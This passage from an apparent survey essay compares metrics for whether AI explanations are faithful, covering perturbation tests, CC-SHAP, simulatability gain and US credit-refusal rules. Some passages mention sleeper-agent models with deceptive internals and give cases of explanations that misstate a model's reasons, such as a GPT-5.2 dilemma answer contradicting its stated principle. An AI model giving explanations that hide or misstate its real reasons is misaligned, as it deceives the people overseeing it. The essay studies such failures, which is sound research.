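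The second part of the LExT score is nearly the same test as the second metric. Both rewrite the explanation to support another answer and check whether the model follows it. This overlap might have produced more agreement, but if nearly every explanation passes this part of LExT, that part adds the same amount to each LExT score and doesn't affect which explanations reach the top quarter.

The top quarter of 310 explanations should contain about 78, but for Llama-3.3-70B it contained at least 131, the number that passed the first metric and failed the second. Many explanations probably had exactly the threshold score, and all of them passed. On a set of 250 maths problems, at least 158 of Mistral-7B's explanations were counted in the top quarter. A percentile is also a strange test of faithfulness, because about a quarter of explanations will pass even if all of them are good or all are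 bad. Some of the disagreement may come from this cut-off, and comparing the second metric's verdicts with the raw LExT scores would show how much.

It is also doubtful whether the second metric measures faithfulness. A model that follows whatever explanation it is given will pass every time, even if its original explanation had nothing to do with its answer.

The choice of metric can still have large practical effects. Dhaini and colleagues used the highest-scoring explanations as worked examples in prompts for the maths problems. Mistral-7B's accuracy was 5.7 percentage points lower than with random examples when they used the first metric to choose the explanations, and 40.5 points lower when they used the second. For Llama-3.3-70B, choosing examples with either metric raised accuracy by at least 35 points.

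### Training for one metric and measuring the others

If several metrics measure the same quality, a model that improves on one should improve on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (May 2026), using a framework called FaithMATE. They have a model write 40 step-by-step explanations for each question and use one metric to pick the best and the worst. They then train the model either on the best explanation alone or on both, teaching it to favour the better one. Finally, they score its new explanations with the other metrics.

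They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the same four ways of altering an explanation as Zaman and Srivastava. Training for one of the four resulting metrics improved another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions, compared with 36 expected by chance. The metrics therefore seem to have something in common, though not a lot. The evidence is also weaker than it appears, because the 72 cases come from only 24 trained models.

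A coin toss may also be too weak a baseline. Accuracy on the science questions rose after every version of the training, in one case from 79% to 99%. If training also made the models more confident, the probability of their answers could fall further when a program damaged the explanation. Several scores could then rise together without the explanations becoming more faithful. Training on pairs picked at random rather than by a metric would show how much of the improvement comes from effects like this.

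Two of the metrics, adding mistakes and paraphrasing, seem to conflict. Training models to score better on adding mistakes worsened their paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, including all six on science questions. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because a model scores well on paraphrasing by keeping its answer when the explanation changes, and on the other three metrics by changing it. A model that becomes more sensitive to any change in its explanation would therefore improve on those three and get worse on paraphrasing.

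FaithMATE also includes a *parametric* metric, which changes the model's weights to make it unlearn one step of the explanation at a time, then checks whether the answer changes. This takes about 20 minutes per explanation on a powerful chip, compared with 0.04 seconds for filler tokens. Sun and colleagues conclude that training a model to score well on the parametric metric brings more consistent gains than training for the others. Training for the parametric metric improved the other metrics, including CC-SHAP, in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions, while training for the others improved the parametric score in 40 of 48.

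The 25 logic cases leave out one trained Llama model, on which four of the five scores fell, while the 48 cases in the other direction include the Llama models trained in the same way. Counting all cases, scores rose in 48 of 60 in the first direction and 40 of 48 in the other (80% and 83%), so the parametric metric's advantage in consistency disappears. The gains in both directions remain. They are harder to attribute to a shared method than agreement among the other metrics is, because the parametric metric alters the model, while the metrics it is compared with alter the text of an explanation.

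## What disagreement between metrics shows

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict over the film review. Researchers have interpreted conflicts like this in at least four ways, each with its own remedy: finding a better metric, deciding what the explanation is supposed to mean, examining the model's internal workings, or measuring whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do.

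### Imperfect measurements of one thing

Disagreement between metrics can be interpreted as measurement error, as when two thermometers in the same room give different readings. On this view, an explanation has one true degree of faithfulness, which every metric measures imperfectly, so it makes sense to keep the metric with the highest diagnosticity.

Some of the disagreement is error. Parcalabescu and Frank ran several tests of free-text explanations three times on the same 100 questions, and the results varied a lot because the models wrote a different explanation each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, notes that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that faithfulness studies rarely measure this sensitivity separately. When one metric deletes a word and another masks it, this sensitivity could explain some of their disagreement.

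The film review has none of these problems. Its probabilities are exact, and both metrics use the same marker. The metrics would still disagree if the table covered all 32 combinations of hidden and visible words. A defender of this view might answer that a metric, like a thermometer, can be precise and still be wrong. But then at least one metric would have to be wrong about the model's internal workings or the meaning of the explanation, because the full table would already contain every fact about how the model responds to hidden words.

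### Different claims about the same answer

Shanklin and colleagues think the problem is that the explanation is ambiguous. A rationale is only a set of words, so it could mean that the answer depended on those words or that they are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. The answer depended on "but", which isn't enough to produce it, whereas "wonderful" is enough even though the answer didn't depend on it. The two metrics can therefore disagree without either being mistaken.

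They describe a metric by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements. In symbols,

faithfulness = 𝒜 [ℓ(s(x), s(x′))], with x′ drawn from ν

Here s is the model's score for its original answer, ν determines the comparison inputs x′, ℓ is the rule for judging a response, and 𝒜 combines the results. Each metric uses the explanation in ν, ℓ or both. In the table, signs are set so that higher values are always better.

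| Metric | Comparison input x′ | Judgement | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the rationale | s(x) − s(x′) | None needed |
| Sufficiency | Rationale alone | s(x′) − s(x) | None needed |
| Infidelity | Input after a random change | −(predicted drop − actual drop)² | Average |

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this form, requiring each new version to rank every pair of explanations as the original does. They leave out methods that retrain the model, such as ROAR.

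To prove that the three metrics in the table can conflict, they invent a model with four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Two of their explanations pick the following pairs:

| Rationale | Score with only these features | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 2 and 3 | 7 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 5 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
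| Features 3 and 4 | 6 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 1 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

Sufficiency ranks the first pair higher, and comprehensiveness ranks the second higher. The disagreement can't come from length, because the rationales are equally long, or from a word like "slow" that counts against the answer, because adding a feature never lowers this model's score. A third explanation gives the features scores of 12, 3, 2 and 1, which are exactly the drops from removing each one alone, so its infidelity on single removals is a perfect 0. But the model scores only 1 when just the top two features are kept, so this explanation's sufficiency is 19, the worst of the three.

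Such reversals are possible because comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the model's response to different inputs, and its response to one only weakly constrains its response to the other. Removing a rationale leaves the rest of the input, so the rationale's comprehensiveness equals the sufficiency score of what remains. The proof doesn't show how often real explanations produce a reversal.

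Shanklin and colleagues also argue from the rewritten formulas, but this argument is weaker than the one from the ambiguity of the rationale. Because each formula reproduces its metric exactly, they conclude that the metrics define different quantities rather than measure one quantity with different errors. That doesn't seem to follow, since an exact formula can include the errors. For example, an exact formula for the reading of a thermometer hanging in the sun would include the effect of sunlight, even if its owner only wanted to measure the air temperature.

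The prompt for a self-explanation can remove much of that ambiguity. Madsen's team asked for words without which the model couldn't determine the sentiment. That is a claim about dependence, so hiding the words is the right test. Someone could ask a model for two lists, the words its answer needs and the words that would be enough, and score both lists on both metrics. If ambiguity causes most of the disagreement, each list should score better than the other on the metric that matches it. If one list scores better on both, error or poor self-knowledge is a likelier cause.

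### Redaction and counterfactual edits in the same scheme

Shanklin and colleagues cover only attributions and rationales, although they expect that a similar analysis may work for counterfactual explanations. They do not show that it does, but extending their scheme this way accounts for several results from the earlier tests.

The redaction check uses the redacted text as its comparison input, and an explanation passes if the answer becomes "unknown" or, under the looser rule, changes at all. An attribution that hides the same words involves the same three choices, so the constructed scores had to tie. Comprehensiveness with the same marker also uses the same comparison input and differs only in how the response is scored. With two labels and the looser rule, an answer flips exactly when its probability falls below 0.50, so a larger drop can't fail the check where a smaller one passes,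 and comprehensiveness can never strictly reverse the check's result.

For counterfactual edits, the comparison input is the edited text, and an edit passes if the model gives the intended new answer. The edited text contains new words that the redacted input doesn't, so the verdicts can reverse, as they do for "but" and "wonderful".

**Minimal edits.** Calling an edit the smallest one that changes the answer also claims that no smaller edit does. Testing that claim takes many comparison inputs, and a single exception refutes it, so the test should use the worst result instead of the average. A model can therefore write edits that nearly always change the answer but are far from minimal, as o3 did.

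The scheme grades one fixed explanation, so it doesn't cover the word-insertion test, which needs a new one for each altered input.

### Consistent outputs or inner workings

The scheme assumes that faithfulness concerns the model's behaviour. Parcalabescu and Frank think an explanation should also describe the process that produced the answer. A model might generate answers and explanations through separate mechanisms whose outputs happen to match. They mention "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, whose outputs could be consistent even though their internal workings are deceptive. Changing the input would expose such a model only if some altered input contained the trigger.

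Self-consistency has been described as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. "Necessary" is too strong for some of the tests, because an explanation that correctly names one of two redundant words can fail the redaction check.

Their own metric, CC-SHAP, works in four steps:

1. Estimate each input token's Shapley value for the answer, by masking parts of the input and recording how the answer's probability changes.
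2. Divide each value by the total size of all the values, to get the token's share of the influence.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the shares.
4. Compare the two lists of shares by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same proportions and −1 means opposite ones.

Suppose the word "but" has 70% of the influence on an answer and "wonderful" has 30%, while their shares of the influence on the explanation are 10% and 90%. CC-SHAP is then 0.49.

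Parcalabescu and Frank compared CC-SHAP with existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, using 100 examples per task. The tests disagreed widely. On an inference task, between 1% and 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. CC-SHAP agreed most often with the word-insertion test. It also varied little between runs, because the influence of the input words stayed nearly the same even when the wording of the explanation changed.

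GPT-2's results show where some of the disagreement comes from. On the inference task it passed 0% of the time when the researchers cut its reasoning short, replaced it with filler or added mistakes, and 100% of the time when they paraphrased it. GPT-2 simply ignored the changes, and only the paraphrasing test counts that as a pass. The other models show a weaker version of this. For 10 of the 11, the pass rates for early answering and paraphrasing on that task add up to between 89% and 105%, as they would if both tests mainly recorded how easily the answer changes. (On two other tasks the sums are more spread out, from 77% to 131%.)

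Opposite scoring rules fit Shanklin's account better than they fit the objection about inner workings. In any case, disagreement between tests isn't evidence for that objection, because the tests could agree perfectly and still reveal nothing about the model's internal process.

The same objection applies to CC-SHAP, as Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge. They argue that it gets closer to the model's workings, but it still masks inputs and records outputs. It also doesn't assess the content of the explanation. Suppose a model writes that a candidate's gender played no part in its decision. The word "woman" in the input may have strongly influenced both the decision and that sentence, in which case CC-SHAP will be high even though the explanation is false.

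*NeuroFaith* (2025) does examine the model's internals, scoring an explanation by the share of its concepts that matter to the model's internal processing. One version checks whether a concept is detectable in the model's internal states, and another checks whether the concept affects the prediction. The two can disagree because a model can represent a concept without using it, so choosing between them again means deciding what the explanation claims. The score covers only the concepts an explanation mentions, so it doesn't penalize leaving out an embarrassing one.

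Sun thinks it is still unclear whether current metrics for free-text explanations measure faithfulness, consistency between outputs or something narrower. Testing behaviour may be enough for a film-review classifier, but not when someone suspects a model of hiding its reasons, because the behaviour that matters may not appear in the test.

### Whether an explanation helps predict the model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from a problem with a well-known test, which adds a misleading hint, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X", and checks whether a model that follows the hint admits it. According to a summary by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such hints reliably, and Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call this the vanishing signal problem. It affects tests that have to mislead the model, but not comprehensiveness or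 the redaction check, because even a very capable model has to get its answer from somewhere in the input.

The paper's alternative is to measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. The researchers turned seven datasets into yes/no or two-way questions, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each question came with a related one, usually a real record that differed in at most two features. They avoided random insertions, which can produce unnatural or irrelevant inputs. Five predictor models saw the original question, the answer and the related question, and guessed how the model would answer the related one, first without its explanation and then with it. The normalised simulatability gain is

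NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, so the NSG is 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations helped predict the answers of all 18 models, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The average NSG was 6.0% on moral dilemmas and 42.8% on diabetes questions. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car kill four men or steer it into four women. It let the men die, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it went against that principle and steered the car into the men. Explanations misled all five predictors in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model.

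Madsen and colleagues had earlier objected to predictive tests because observers may rely on their knowledge of the world instead of the explanation. Subtracting the accuracy without an explanation removes part of this problem, but an explanation may also help by reminding the observer of relevant facts. To check, the researchers replaced each model's explanations with ones from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, which is evidence of some self-knowledge. But the replacements still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the predictive value didn't depend on the model explaining itself.

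An explanation can also help someone predict a model's behaviour without being faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns descriptions of models' internal states, counts a description as faithful only if the state plays the role the description gives it.

Prediction doesn't settle the dispute over the film review either. Suppose an observer expects the answer to flip if the word an explanation names is replaced or hidden, and to stay the same otherwise. For the two edits that replace "wonderful" with "awful" or "but" with "and", explanation B gives two correct predictions and A gives none. For the two versions that hide one of those words behind a marker, A gives two correct predictions and B gives none. The result depends on which related inputs the researcher chooses, which is the first of Shanklin's three choices. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*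 makes that choice openly, and real records are a reasonable option if the explanation's readers will meet real cases.

### Which reasons a bank must give

US lenders have to make these choices when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle an applicant to the principal reasons for a refusal. The models involved usually use tabular data instead of text, but the same metrics apply to factors such as credit history.

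In its official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and include every principal reason. The lender must give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. So the notice has to be faithful, whether or not it is plausible, and can't name factors the system never scored. The CFPB also discourages padding the list, since it thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

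The interpretation doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, but it gives two examples. The first is to choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed. The second uses the average of all applicants instead. Any method with substantially similar results to either one is also acceptable. The two methods can rank the factors differently, and either ranking is acceptable. For example, an applicant might get 20 points for credit history and 15 for card use, when people who just passed average 35 on each and all applicants average 50 and 40. Card use is the larger shortfall by the first method (20 points against 15), and credit history is the larger by the second (30 against 25).

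Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, divides it among the factors using Shapley values, and reports the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the applicant fell short of approval. The bank's researchers allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of each factor. The CFPB's first example supports a reference near the threshold but its second doesn't, so the rules support one less clearly than Shanklin and colleagues suggest.

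The problem is worse when factors interact. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 points to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 each to credit history and card use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the card use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the card-use figure was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

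Comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree on the same case. Removing a factor here means replacing it with the approved applicant's value. All four factors together add 9.5.

| Reasons in the notice | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Late payments and short history | 7 | 6.5 |

The bank's notice scores higher on sufficiency, and the alternative scores higher on comprehensiveness. Which metric is better depends on the purpose of the notice. Congress wanted notices to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors and improve their position. The second aim favours comprehensiveness here, because comprehensiveness gives full weight to a factor whose correction would make a large difference. But that aim wouldn't always favour single-factor corrections. If either of two problems is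 enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so an applicant needs to hear about both. A notice with four reasons would avoid the conflict in this example, but real scoring systems often have many more than four factors.

The objection about inner workings is weaker here, because the rules don't require lenders to describe how a factor affected the decision. A lender can list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short, so a lawful notice may do little to help the applicant predict what would change the result.

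Recent regulation doesn't narrow the choice of metric for an auditor faced with the two notices in the table. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect in July 2026, including an end to liability for policies that are neutral on their face but have discriminatory effects. Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty to give reasons is unchanged. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for AI that covers credit decisions. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports an objection from the advocacy group Better Markets that the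 framework ignores refusals without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse decision and independent audits of lending models.
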